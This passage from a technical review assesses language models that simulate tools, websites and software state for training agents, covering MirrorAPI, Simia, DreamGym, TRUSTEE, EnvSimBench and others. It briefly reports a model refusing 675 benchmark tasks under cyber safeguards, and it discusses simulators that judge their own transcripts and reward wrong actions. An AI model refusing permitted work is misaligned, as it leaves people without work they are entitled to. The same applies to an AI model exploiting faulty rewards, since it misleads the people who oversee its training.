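| Unfamiliar APIs, failed calls | 89.9 | 10.7 |

"Familiar" means the API appeared in the training data, though the test calls did not. Surprisingly, MirrorAPI does best on the familiar APIs with the fewest training examples. GPT-4o, which had no such training, shows the same pattern, so those APIs probably have more predictable responses.

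The high score on failed calls is useful because an agent needs to learn from error messages. But these calls came from only 22 APIs, and all the failures involved parameters, so a simulator could score well by learning a few standard messages.

Successful calls to unfamiliar APIs are the best test of whether a model can imitate any documented system, and accuracy on these calls falls by more than half. MirrorAPI's lead over GPT-4o on them is also small, at 69.9 to 63.1 on cosine similarity, which compares meaning. No simulator could score 100, since documentation doesn't contain tomorrow's weather or the current price of a flight. A second experiment suggests that recorded calls matter more than documentation. MirrorAPI scored 27.1 on 200 calls from StableToolBench's cache, and 84.9 after further training on about 110,500 other calls from the same cache.

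GPT-4 Turbo's simulated API responses convinced human judges in 2024, while GPT-4o's matched the real ones poorly in 2025. The models differ, but the two results are compatible because a response can look exactly like a real one and still contain different facts.

### Has MirrorAPI reconciled the three goals?

The main evidence is the comparison described earlier, in which agents scored about as well with MirrorAPI as with real APIs on 158 queries. GPT-4o wrote each query for a random selection of two to five working APIs. Three agents each attempted the queries with two search methods, and the scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with real APIs for every agent and method.

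This is good evidence that MirrorAPI's responses are useful to an agent, but it has limits. With 158 queries, each score has a standard error of up to 4 points, so the test could miss a modest gap. Equal averages also don't show that agents succeeded on the same queries. The researchers drew the APIs from the whole working collection, and the training data covered nearly all of it, so the test is weak evidence about unfamiliar tools. The judges were language models, which can judge an answer's completeness more easily than its factual accuracy.

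MirrorAPI has a strong claim to stability because its developers can freeze the model and turn off random sampling, so that the same input should always produce the same response. It is also easy to scale in one sense, since a laboratory can run many copies of a 7B model. But adding a tool accurately requires recorded calls to it (the training data has about 13 examples per API on average), and the tool has to be working when the developer makes those calls. Realism is high for recorded APIs and much lower for the rest.

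MirrorAPI therefore combines stability, scalability and realism for simple APIs that someone has already recorded. This is valuable because recordings of an API that is going out of service can keep it usable for years, but it doesn't establish the broader claim that a model can simulate any documented system. Each response also depends only on the documentation and the current request, so the simulator can't account for earlier calls, such as one that cancelled an order. Guo and colleagues suggest adding connection failures through the instructions or by hand, which would be easy, but they did not test it.

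Others have continued in this direction. *GTM* (2025) also trains a model specifically to simulate tools, as does *Qwen-AgentWorld*.

### Simia: writing the whole trajectory at once

For training, a simulator has to produce long interactions, and it may not need to match one particular database. *Simia* takes the simplest approach. To make data for supervised fine-tuning, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, start from a small set of existing trajectories and go through four stages:

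1. A language model checks that each existing trajectory completes its task, makes sense and has the right format.
2. The system puts one of these trajectories into a prompt, along with the tool descriptions and the rules the agent must follow.
3. GPT-5 or o4-mini writes a new trajectory in a single pass, playing the customer, the agent and the tools.
4. A program repairs formatting errors and discards trajectories that call tools which don't exist.

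Li and colleagues produced 90,000 customer-service trajectories from about 5,000, and 30,000 office-work trajectories from only 76. No tool runs at any point, and the last stage checks only the form of each trajectory. If the model writes that a $48.00 order led to a refund of $84.00, that stage won't catch the error. They acknowledge that the data can be only as correct as the model that wrote it.

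In Simia's version for reinforcement learning, o4-mini responds to each call as the agent makes it, based on the tool descriptions, the expected format, the conversation so far and one example trajectory. At the end, o4-mini also judges whether the agent completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

In one example, the agent requests the details of a customer called nina_cho_7712. The simulator has no customer database and the example trajectory contains no such call, so the simulator reasons that it should invent something plausible. It makes up an email address, a New York street address, a date of birth and a "regular" membership level. It also includes reservation T702LM, which had come up earlier, so that the record is consistent with the conversation.

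### UI-Simulator: pages that never existed

A web page is harder to imitate than a tool's response, because it has a layout and may contain hundreds of elements. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to create each page in three steps. If the agent types "sneakers" into a shop's search box, the model first predicts in a sentence that a page of search results will appear. It then drafts the content in free-form prose to encourage variety. Finally, it converts the draft into a structured list of buttons, links and text, each with a position on the page.

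The positions matter because an agent sees only part of a page at a time. An element is visible if its box overlaps the window. When the agent scrolls, a simple program moves the window and reveals elements that were already there, so the language model cannot change them during the scroll. Programs also handle a few other predictable actions.

A second version of UI-Simulator uses a small collection of real transitions from the site where the agent will later work. It finds the recorded transition most like the current situation and gives it to the model as a guide, so the new page can resemble the real site without copying it.

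In the practice sessions, another copy of GPT-4o-mini acts as a teacher and proposes a small goal for the current page, such as opening the account page. When it judges that goal complete, it proposes another, such as checking past orders. A model writes the task instruction only after the session, choosing one that the actions would have fulfilled, and the teacher rewrites its reasoning to fit. This avoids impossible tasks, because the instruction is based on actions already taken.

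The step-by-step goals also make the data more varied. Without them, the teacher kept choosing the same one or two elements on a page. Wang and colleagues represented each task's meaning as a vector and found that capturing 90% of the variation took 118 dimensions without the goals and 153 with them.

Another argument for simulating websites with a language model is that real sites can be worse places to gather experience. A search may return nothing because the shop doesn't sell the product, and a developer with three test accounts will see only three sets of account settings. A simulator can produce a full page of results for any search and a different account every time. But an agent trained this way may rarely see an empty results page, which is common on real sites.

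An extension called UI-Simulator-Grow ranks tasks by how far the agent's choices differ from the teacher's and keeps the middle half, leaving out tasks that are already easy or still too hard. It then writes variations of the remaining tasks, for example by changing a search for running shoes into one for slippers.

### DreamGym: reasoning about what happens next

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train a model to simulate the environment and use it for reinforcement learning. Their system, DreamGym, describes a web page as a list of its elements without the underlying code, so the simulator has less text to generate and the agent has less to read.

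Before each response, the simulator receives the task, the history of the session and several similar steps from a store of past experience. It reasons about the effect of the agent's action, then outputs the next state and a reward, which is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise.

The training data consist of recorded steps, for instance from agents on WebArena's public leaderboard. For each step, a language model writes an explanation, R\*, of why action a in state s led to the next state s′. Training then minimises the average of

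−log P(R\* | s, a, H, D) − log P(s′ | s, a, R\*, H, D),

where H is the history and D the set of similar past steps. The first term is small when the simulator finds the reference explanation likely, and the second when the explanation leads it to the state that was actually recorded. The formula has no separate term for the reward, although the explanations cover it.

The store of experience starts with real data and grows as the agent trains. Adding new simulated sessions keeps the store relevant to what the agent is currently doing, but could also spread mistakes, because a rule the simulator invented may enter the store and influence the simulator's later responses.

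DreamGym creates new tasks by varying existing ones, and gives priority to those on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The simulator can generate whatever pages a task needs, so nobody has to check that the task is possible on a real site. This saves a lot of labour, but some of the tasks may not be possible there.

This case depends on Chen and colleagues' claim that an agent needs varied, informative experience in which actions have sensible consequences, but not a perfectly realistic environment. If they are right, many of MirrorAPI's errors on unfamiliar APIs would do little harm in training.

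### One small model for everything

Simia still needs existing tasks and an expensive model. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements. Its system, TRUSTEE, uses Qwen3-8B, a free model that can run locally, to write the tasks, simulate the user and the tools, and act as the judge. The only other input is a collection of tool descriptions from ToolBench.

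For each task, the system picks up to ten tools. The model generates a user, the user's goal, an opening message and a list of the tools the agent should need. The agent then attempts the task eight times. After each attempt, the model gives a reward of 1 if the agent met all the criteria, 0 if it met most of them and −1 if it did badly.

Difficulty ranges from 1 to 100. If the average reward in a batch rises above 0.5, the level goes up by three, and if it drops below 0, the level goes down by three. At higher levels the agent has more tools to choose from, gets vaguer requests and shorter instructions, and is judged more strictly. A coded environment could vary some of these too, but with a language model the developer only has to change the prompt.

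In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was both the simulator and the agent, so the model was training itself. Tang and colleagues explain that this can work because the simulator is given the user's real goal and the expected tools, while the agent has to infer them from the conversation. Checking an attempt against a known goal is also easier than finding the right actions. The simulator can therefore give useful feedback without being more capable than the agent.

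| Test | Qwen3-8B before, % | After TRUSTEE, % |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn tool use | 39.9 | 46.4 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| τ²-bench, shop | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 15.8 | 17.5 |

BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests how well models call tools. Chance in the choice of test questions would not easily explain the 6.5-point gain there, but the gain comes from a single training run. The three gains on τ²-bench total only six tasks out of 278. *EnvScaler*, which generates its environments as code, reached 44.5% on the same BFCL test, but did better than TRUSTEE when the agent was the smaller Qwen3-4B.

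A bigger simulator didn't reliably help. When Tang and colleagues replaced the 8B model with a 397B model, compressed to save memory, the score on multi-turn tool use was 41.3%. The compression may be partly responsible, but the result is a reason not to assume that a stronger model always makes a better environment.

TRUSTEE was much less effective with stateful tools. For an untrained base model, practice with ToolBench's tools, which Tang and colleagues treat as stateless, raised the multi-turn score from 0 to 7.9%. Practice with EnvScaler's stateful tools raised it to only 1.0%. EnvScaler's collection was also much smaller, so lack of variety may account for some of the difference. Still, the result fits the main suspicion about language-model simulators, that they lose track of what has changed. The benchmark EnvSimBench tests this directly.

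### GenEnv: a simulator that sets the difficulty

TRUSTEE adjusts difficulty by a fixed rule. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, who are a different group from the one behind MirrorAPI, train the simulator to do it. If the agent succeeds on k of n versions of a task, its success rate is p̂ = k/n, and the simulator's reward is

R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²).

This is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly it falls on either side. The target is one half because, when an attempt earns either 1 or 0, the strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of success. That product is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and zero for tasks that the agent always or never solves.

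The agent's success rate on the generated tasks began at 13.8% and then stayed mostly between 40% and 60%, while its average response grew from 137 to 204 tokens. The trained agent scored 45.8% on a validation set from BFCL, compared with 43.8% for an agent trained on a fixed set of examples from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. That set was about 3.3 times as large as the original training data.

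GenEnv writes tasks for the agent and does not predict how a system would respond, although the paper calls it an environment simulator. For tool calls, the agent's reward depends on exactly matching a target action, and the tests split longer tasks into separate steps. The results support adapting task difficulty to the agent, which a developer could also do in environments built from replicas or code.

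### What it costs to run

An environment written in code costs almost nothing per call once it is built, while a language model simulator costs little to build but more to run, because the model has to generate every response. Tang and colleagues estimate that one training run of 25,600 attempts needs about 100 million tokens from the simulator, or roughly 4,000 per attempt. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the run would cost $1,000, enough to pay for about 280 of VeriEnv's copied websites.

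Using a language model as the environment is affordable if the model is small and runs locally. TRUSTEE trained Qwen3-8B in 30 hours on eight graphics processors, four for the agent and four for the simulator. EnvScaler took 170 hours on the same hardware because its tasks are more complex, even though its environments are code. Methods that train on existing examples of single tool calls took about 20 hours. A simulator may well be cheaper for a developer who needs a few hundred attempts with each of a thousand tools, but code will be cheaper for millions of attempts in one shop environment.

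### When invented facts matter

An agent can learn to use tools even when their results are made up, so supporters have a good answer to the complaint that a simulator invents things. To look up the weather in Seattle, for example, the agent has to choose the right tool, enter the right city and date, and report the result accurately, and it can learn to do all of this with invented weather data.

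The answer is weaker when a fact determines the right action. Suppose an airline gives gold members a free second bag. The agent should charge $50 if the simulator invents a "regular" membership and nothing if it invents a gold one. Simia runs o4-mini with a setting that allows random variation, so two attempts at the same task could involve customers with different memberships. Group Relative Policy Optimization would then compare an easy version of the task with a hard one and attribute the difference to the agent. The builder can prevent this by writing the important facts into the prompt before the attempts begin, though with enough such facts the prompt becomes a small database.

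The simulator may also be too helpful. TRUSTEE's tool simulator receives the user's goal along with the tool call, and DreamGym's receives the task. A real flight search doesn't have access to the user's goal, but a simulator that does may return a flight that fits it perfectly, at the right price. The agent then gets little practice handling searches that don't find what the user wants.

### When the simulator is also the judge

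Simia, DreamGym and TRUSTEE all take their rewards from the model that simulates the system. Suppose the agent tries to cancel an order that has already shipped, and the simulator wrongly confirms the cancellation. The transcript then shows that the cancellation worked. If the same model judges the transcript, it is likely to make the same mistake and reward the agent. Reinforcement learning will then make the action more common, and nothing inside the simulation will reveal the mistake.

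Tang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B as a judge on 410 attempts, most of them with a known verdict. It was right 87% of the time. It accepted 93% of the correct attempts, but 28% of those it accepted were wrong according to a strict program. Some of these disagreements may be errors by the program. A manual check of 20 attempts by Qwen3-8B that the program had rejected found that ten were correct.

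This is respectable accuracy for a small model, but the test used an existing dataset of tool calls with stored answers, so it measures how well the model judges the agent's ordinary mistakes. It does not measure how often the model would detect its own mistakes as a simulator.

StableToolBench has a similar weakness as a test, because GPT-4 Turbo both imitates the missing APIs and judges the answers. People checked 50 of its judgements and found 74% correct, so even if the judge is consistent, as a benchmark requires, it still makes many mistakes.

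A developer can reduce the risk by using a different model as the judge, or by comparing the agent's tool calls with a list fixed in advance, as GenEnv does. TRUSTEE gives its judge such a list, but the same 8B model wrote it. Tests outside the simulation are a stronger safeguard. Qwen3-8B neither wrote nor marked BFCL, so the gains on that test show that TRUSTEE's rewards taught the agent something useful.

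## How accurately language models track the state of a simulated system

When an agent cancels an order, a language-model simulator must write a believable reply and work out what the shop's records now contain, because later replies depend on them. An environment written as code updates the records by running a function. Some developers assume that a model can reach the same result by reasoning, while others doubt this and insist on code. TRUSTEE's weak results with stateful tools give some support to the doubters.

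*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) tested how well language models predict the next state of a text game, either in full or as a list of changes. In *RLVR-World* (2025), a model trained on this task by reinforcement learning was right 73.57% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 33.14% of the time when it changed something.

### 400 steps with known answers

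Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, ran a similar test with software tools. They let GPT-4o-mini act for up to 30 steps in each of 191 environments that EnvScaler had written as code. The running program recorded the state before and after every call. They then chose 400 steps from these records, covering 167 environments.

For each step, the model receives the full state s, the agent's call and the code of the tool. It returns a response ô and a list of changes Δ̂, each of which adds, modifies or deletes something at a named place in the state. An evaluation program applies the list to s and compares the results with the true response o and the true new state s′:

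- response match = 1 if ô = o, and 0 otherwise
- state match = 1 if Apply(s, Δ̂) = s′, and 0 otherwise

Both measures require an exact match, so a single wrong field makes the whole state wrong. The test is easier in other ways. The prompt contains the state and the tool's rules, whereas Simia's simulator has to infer the state from the conversation and guess the rules. Each step also starts from the true state, so an error cannot affect the next step.

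| Model | State right when nothing should change, % | State right when something should change, % | Response right when something should change, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100 | 23.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 22.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 22.7 | 72.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99 | 22.7 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 21.3 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 17.3 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 10.0 | 68.7 |

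The near-perfect scores in the first column are easy to achieve, because a program that always answered "no changes" would score 100% there. The same program would score 25% on the whole benchmark, compared with 42.3% for the best model, Qwen3.5. Claude and MiniMax had low response scores largely because of formatting. They often returned only the message and left out the structure around it.

### Counting the changes in a cancellation

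In the shop example, cancelling order 1042 changes three things: the order's status, the list of refunds and the number of jackets in stock. A shop that also stores the cancellation time and adds an entry to an activity log would need five changes. The next table shows the range of state accuracy across the seven models by number of changes. The last column comes from a larger set that Liu and colleagues made later, with 100 steps for each number of changes.

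| Changes | Steps in the original set | State right, original set, % | State right, larger set, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 36–72 | 53–81 |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28 | 22–39 |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36 | 0–30 |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30 | 11–19 |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4 | 1–6 |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8 | 3–9 |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28 | 1–9 |

On these figures, even the best model would get the simple cancellation right about a third of the time, and the fuller version almost never. When a call made five or more changes, many models returned an empty list, as if nothing had changed.

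Liu and colleagues call this drop a "state-change cliff", but accuracy doesn't fall steadily with each added change. For example, the models did well on a call that blocks ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar, because all ten changes follow the same pattern. A cancellation is harder because it alters different kinds of records, and the model has to work out each change separately.

### A correct reply with the wrong records behind it

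The most troublesome errors don't show in the simulator's response. For example, the simulator might return the same message as the real tool, saying that order 1042 is cancelled and $48.00 refunded, but have no refund in its records. Such omissions are typical. When the model got the state wrong on steps with three or more changes, it left out newly added records in 68% to 79% of the cases that required them.

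If the simulator doesn't record the refund for a returned jacket, the agent has no way to notice. It tells the customer that the refund is on its way, and a verifier that checks for the refund then marks a correct attempt as failed. If the simulator records the refund but doesn't add the jacket back to stock, the attempt may pass, but a later search will show 11 jackets instead of 12.

Liu and colleagues report that, for DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, 50% to 64% of the state errors on steps with three or more changes came with a correct response. Their totals imply a higher share. GLM-5 gave 198 correct responses on these 250 steps but only 42 correct states, so at least 156 of its 208 state errors, or 75%, came with a correct response. For Gemini, the minimum is 61%. The published range would fit these totals if it were a share of all 250 steps rather than of the errors.

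Other errors are visible to the agent and would teach it during training to avoid correct calls. In one step, a call submitted three wildlife observations, and the real tool accepted them. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of one another, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models wrongly rejected them for invalid latitudes. In another step, the state in the prompt listed a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek refused to complete it, saying it was "already completed".

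### How errors could build up over ten steps

The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that a rollout has ten calls, of which seven look something up and three change something. Suppose also that the simulator keeps the state right on 99% of the lookups and on a share w of the changes, that errors are independent, and that nothing corrects them later. The chance that the state is still right at the end is 0.99⁷ × w³. With the best score from the original 400 steps as w, this gives:

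| Each changing call alters | w | State right after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One field | 72% | 35% |
| Three fields | 36% | 4% |
| Five fields | 4% | under 0.01% |

If all ten calls in a rollout were equally hard, a simulator would need about 99% accuracy on each call to keep the state correct in nine rollouts out of ten.

The illustration exaggerates the harm in one way, because it includes errors in fields that are never read again. But it also assumes that the simulator has the tool's code, which most simulators don't have.

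*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested simulation by a language model over whole rollouts. An agent attempted 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game, while a prompted language model simulated the game. The agent succeeded in 97% of the tasks in the simulation, but when the researchers replayed the same actions in the real game, only 3% of the attempts succeeded.

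In one documented case, the agent used the command `put`, which the game doesn't support. The simulator reported that the object was in place and stayed consistent with that false report to the end, so better memory alone wouldn't have helped.

### Is the test too strict?

Exact matching penalises values that no model could predict. One call in EnvSimBench verifies a one-time password and changes five fields, including the time of verification. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields but predicted a time 34 seconds off, so its predicted state counted as wrong.

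Timestamps and other values that depend on the moment of execution explain only a minority of the errors. On steps with three or more changes, they were involved in 23% to 28% of state errors for the six of seven models included in this breakdown. GPT-5.4 got 19% of these steps right, and would reach only about 42% even if every error involving such a value became a success. The paper does not give the share for steps with exactly five changes, so timestamps may account for more of the very low scores there.

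Some groups in the original benchmark had as few as four steps, so one answer could move a score by 25 points. The larger set reduces this concern because it has 100 steps for each number of changes. Accuracy on it was still between 1% and 6% with five changes. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini's accuracy was 72% to 88% with one change and about 2% to 10% with five.

The main runs had the models' reasoning mode switched off, which matters because reasoning should help with working through code. Liu and colleagues repeated the original 400 steps with reasoning on. On steps that should change the state, state accuracy rose from 10.0–23.0% to 19.0–24.7%. DeepSeek gained nine points, and no other model gained more than three. The best overall score was 43.5%. Reasoning sometimes improved responses much more than states. On state-changing steps, Claude's response accuracy rose from 12.0%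 to 60.7%, while its state accuracy rose only from 17.3% to 19.7%.

A more basic objection to exact matching is that it treats all errors alike. The benchmark in *Qwen-AgentWorld* requires an exact match only where the commands determine the correct output, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written. Its judge checks only the format and range of timestamps and process numbers.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, examine whether an error in the simulated state would change what the agent does. They altered WebShop pages by removing either irrelevant products or the product the agent was about to choose. A word-overlap score rated the page without the target product as more accurate (0.96 against 0.80) because it had lost fewer words. A GPT-4o judge also wrongly rated that page higher.

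Their alternative takes the agent's next recorded action, a\*, and uses a fixed reference model to estimate how likely that action is after the predicted page ŝ and after the real page s:

R = −|ℓ(a\* | h, ŝ) − ℓ(a\* | h, s)|

In this formula, h is the history and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. R reaches its maximum of zero when both pages make the action equally likely. Huang and colleagues then trained a simulator to raise R. Its exact-match accuracy on WebShop barely changed, going from 79.05% to 79.19%. They also tested whether actions that an agent chose in the simulation would work when replayed in the real shop. Of the tasks that a Qwen3-8B agent could solve in the real shop, the share also solved by replaying these actions rose from 34.5% to 48.3%. For GPT-5, the share rose only from 73% to 74%.

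So exact matching can miss an improvement that matters. But R covers only the agent's next action. If that action is to write to the customer, a missing refund record doesn't affect R, although it may determine the verifier's verdict. Silent errors are therefore hard to detect with R, and comparing states exactly remains the better way to find them.

### What newer models can do

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in October 2026, including several much newer ones. Its 1,632 tasks cover code, office software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. The model receives only the earlier actions and responses, so it has to reconstruct the state itself, as most simulators do. It then predicts the response to one more action, and a real program supplies the correct answer.

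GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.57%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 28.13%. Claude Opus 5.5 came third at 26.35%, but it refused 675 tasks, nearly all because of safeguards against cyber misuse. It was correct on about 45% of the tasks it answered.

| Effect of the action | Average success of the 20 models, % |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 43.49 |
| Changes one thing that the action names | 27.12 |
| Changes two or more things, all named | 27.54 |
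| Also changes something the action doesn't name | 5.10 |

The last row covers cases like the cancellation, where the stock count changes even though the call never mentions jackets. However, 945 of the 977 tasks in this group are long artificial audits, and a single wrong value makes the whole answer count as wrong. In one of them, a hidden number changes 49 times over 720 steps and the program never prints it. GPT-6 Astra worked out the right value on the request the researchers examined. Grok 4.6 got the value wrong and then applied every rule to it correctly. An ordinary shop is much easier, so the 5% figure doesn't apply to it.

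GPT-6 Astra solved 34.29% of the tasks in this group, and the next best model solved 8.39%. Progress is therefore recent and mostly limited to one model. GlobeBench tests one step at a time, so it does not measure how a simulator's own errors build up.

### Training a specialist

General models may do badly because they weren't trained for this task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a very small model, on 6,230 steps from environments outside the benchmark. It got 45.3% of the states right overall, compared with 42.3% for the best general model without reasoning. The difference is 12 steps out of 400 and could be due to chance, but even if the 4B model only matches the largest ones, it is much cheaper to run.

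The specialist model was eight to ten points ahead of the best general model on steps with one to four changes. It scored only 2% on steps with five changes, so training on this scale didn't remove the main weakness. A version trained only on steps that change the state had higher state accuracy, at 47.5%, but never gave the right response when a call failed or changed nothing.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for specialists. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 40,000 recorded trajectories from each of three text games, 70,000 from WebShop, and 160,000 single calls from StableToolBench. The consistency ratio below is the agents' success rate when the researchers replayed their simulated actions in the real environment, divided by their normal success rate there.

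| Environment | Best prompted model, exact match, % | Trained 7B model, exact match, % | Consistency ratio of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld, science experiments | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld, text adventures | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66.1 | 79.1 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 48.9 | not applicable |

In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the trained model reaches or nearly reaches the 99% accuracy required in the ten-step illustration, and most of the agents' successful runs still succeed when replayed. This shows that a language model can track a small world with fixed rules. However, the scores measure accuracy on the text that the environment returns, not on its hidden records, and accuracy drops when the content is open-ended. Training also required tens of thousands of trajectories from the real environment,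 so a developer needs to already have a working copy or a large archive of recordings.

A specialist model's skill may also not transfer to other tests. Training raised the larger *Qwen-AgentWorld* model's score from 54.74 to 58.71 on its developers' own benchmark, and the smaller model's from 47.73 to 56.39. On *GlobeBench*, the smaller model scored 14.46% after this training and ranked 15th of 20. Saban and colleagues did not test the model it was trained from, so the training may still have helped.

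### Keeping the state outside the model

Another remedy is to store the state in a separate document, so that the simulator doesn't have to reconstruct it from the conversation. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model updates this document after each tool call. If the model invents the result of a lookup, such as a customer's "regular" membership, it can save that too, so that the customer keeps the same membership for the rest of the rollout.

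*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) requires every fact in the state to have been there at the start or created by an authorised tool call. The simulator must return an error for any transaction that the state doesn't contain. The system scored 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool results over 49,331 conversations. This rating can't be compared with EnvSimBench's exact matches.

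Storing the state prevents forgetting, but a wrong update will be stored too. EnvSimBench's prompts already contain the full, correct state, and the models still got most of the changes to it wrong.

Trace2Env, a system proposed by Long and colleagues, checks each update to the simulated state before saving it. It first extracts rules and examples from recordings of the real environment. During a rollout, a language model looks up relevant rules and examples, then proposes a response and a list of state changes. A program tries the changes on a copy of the state and rejects any that break the known rules. In ALFWorld, the agent succeeded 88% of the time in this simulation and 85% of the time when the researchers replayed its actions in the real game, compared with 3% for the prompted simulator. On 40 tasks in SciWorld, the improvement was smaller, from 45% to 60%.

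The recordings probably account for much of this. In separate tests of single responses, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, plain prompting scored 69.5 out of 100. Adding only the stored state and the checks raised the score to 70.8, while adding only the knowledge from the recordings raised it to 74.4. The full system scored 75.9.

### Leaving the changes to code

Every prompt in EnvSimBench includes the tool's code, which a developer could run directly. The program would make all five changes correctly and insert the actual time, and it would be faster and cheaper than any language model. There is very little reason to have a model predict the state when the code is available.

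When a tool's code isn't available, a language model can write a simulated version once. *MCP-Persona* has a language model write a Python program for each tool, based on recorded successful and failed calls. The model also writes a module that loads, searches, changes and saves the data between calls. It may still misunderstand a rule, but a developer can correct the mistake once for all later rollouts, as with other generated environments.

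Code is less useful for content that follows no compact rules, such as search results, product reviews or a colleague's reply to an email. For such content, a program can determine what happened while a language model writes the text. Real data can also help. When Li and colleagues started simulated WebShop sessions from real search results, the consistency ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

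## How much realism does learning need?

An agent trained in a simulated shop that fails to record refunds may still learn how to find an order, choose the right tool call and read the reply. To find out how much such errors matter, researchers train an agent in an imperfect environment and test it in a different one. Any improvement could come from a close resemblance between the training environment and the test, practice in many different environments, or especially helpful feedback. Most experiments change more than one of these at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

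### Practice in a simulator and in the original benchmark

Simia, in which o4-mini plays the part of the software, produced one of the more surprising results. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simulated trajectories of office work. They then gave it reinforcement learning on tasks that use one office app, either in the simulator or in OfficeBench, the benchmark that the simulator imitates. The test tasks in OfficeBench needed two or three apps:

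| Training | Two apps, % | Three apps, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 10.9 |
| Fine-tuning on simulated trajectories | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning in OfficeBench | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Li and colleagues think the simulator's error messages gave the agent its advantage. In their example, OfficeBench returned a fixed failure message, while the simulator's message gave the reason, which was that an appointment overlapped with a lunch break. The agent could then change its plan and earn the reward. It kept its advantage in the test, where the messages were terse again, so it had not come to depend on the explanations.

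The evidence for this is thin. The comparison involves a single 7B model, and the published percentages fit test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, which would put training in the simulator ahead by two tasks in one and three in the other. In the simulator, o4-mini also decided the rewards, so the two kinds of training may have differed in their grading as well as their messages. OfficeBench is also a constructed environment, so "real" here means a program written by the benchmark's builders, who could add better error messages to it.

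Fine-tuning on simulated trajectories had a larger effect than reinforcement learning did. Agents trained on simulated trajectories did better on τ²-bench than agents trained on the same number from the original environments, and about as well on OfficeBench and AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks. A simulator can also produce many more trajectories. Qwen3-8B averaged 35.7% on τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks after fine-tuning on the 5,000 original trajectories, and 49.3% after fine-tuning on the 90,000 that Simia generated from them.

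Chen and colleagues compared DreamGym with original benchmarks more broadly, using three small models and two methods of reinforcement learning. These are the average success rates over the six combinations:

| Reinforcement learning | WebShop, % | ALFWorld, % | WebArena-Lite, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 steps in the benchmark | 64.2 | 69.5 | 6.4 |
| Simulator only | 62.5 | 63.9 | 11.8 |
| Simulator, then 5,000 steps in the benchmark | 70.2 | 70.9 | 12.2 |

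The simulator was on a par with the benchmark in WebShop, but in ALFWorld it did worse in all six combinations, by 5.6 points on average, although Chen and colleagues describe it as on a par in both. A simulator's mistakes may matter more in household tasks with fixed rules than in shopping.

The simulator's lead on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, has a different cause, which is that the benchmark itself was hard to train in. Reinforcement learning there scored hardly better than imitation of recorded trajectories, which Chen and colleagues attribute to rare rewards, limited exploration and the lack of a practical way to reset the sites at scale. The absolute scores are also low. Chen and colleagues write that agents trained in DreamGym exceeded 30% on WebArena-Lite, but their results table lists scores between 9.1% and 14.5%.

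The last row of the table is the most useful to a developer. An agent that practised in the simulator first needed only a sixteenth as many steps in the benchmark to match or beat one trained only there. A short period of training in the benchmark can apparently correct much of what the simulator got wrong. However, DreamGym's simulator had itself learned from recordings of the benchmarks, so all of these results still depended on real data.

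### Access to the target environment

UI-Simulator provides a more direct test of fidelity, because Wang and colleagues ran it with and without recordings of the environment where the agent would later work. They tested the agents on WebArena and AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone-app tasks.

| Source of the training pages | WebArena, % | AndroidWorld, % |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Simulator without recordings | 6.3 | 8.6 |
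| Simulator with a few recordings of the target | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| The same method, run in the target itself | 4.3 | 4.7 and 9.1 (two comparisons) |

The recordings helped the agent solve one more of the 812 tasks on WebArena and five more of the 116 on AndroidWorld. The simulator's own training probably included many websites, so recordings of websites may have added less than recordings of phone apps.

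Training on a similar number of trajectories collected in the target environment worked worse than training on invented pages. Wang and colleagues blame the failed searches and look-alike account pages described earlier. On WebArena, though, the difference was 51 solved tasks against 35, which could still be due to chance. An agent that solves 6% of its tasks has also learned only the easiest skills, and a stronger agent may run into the limits of an invented website sooner.

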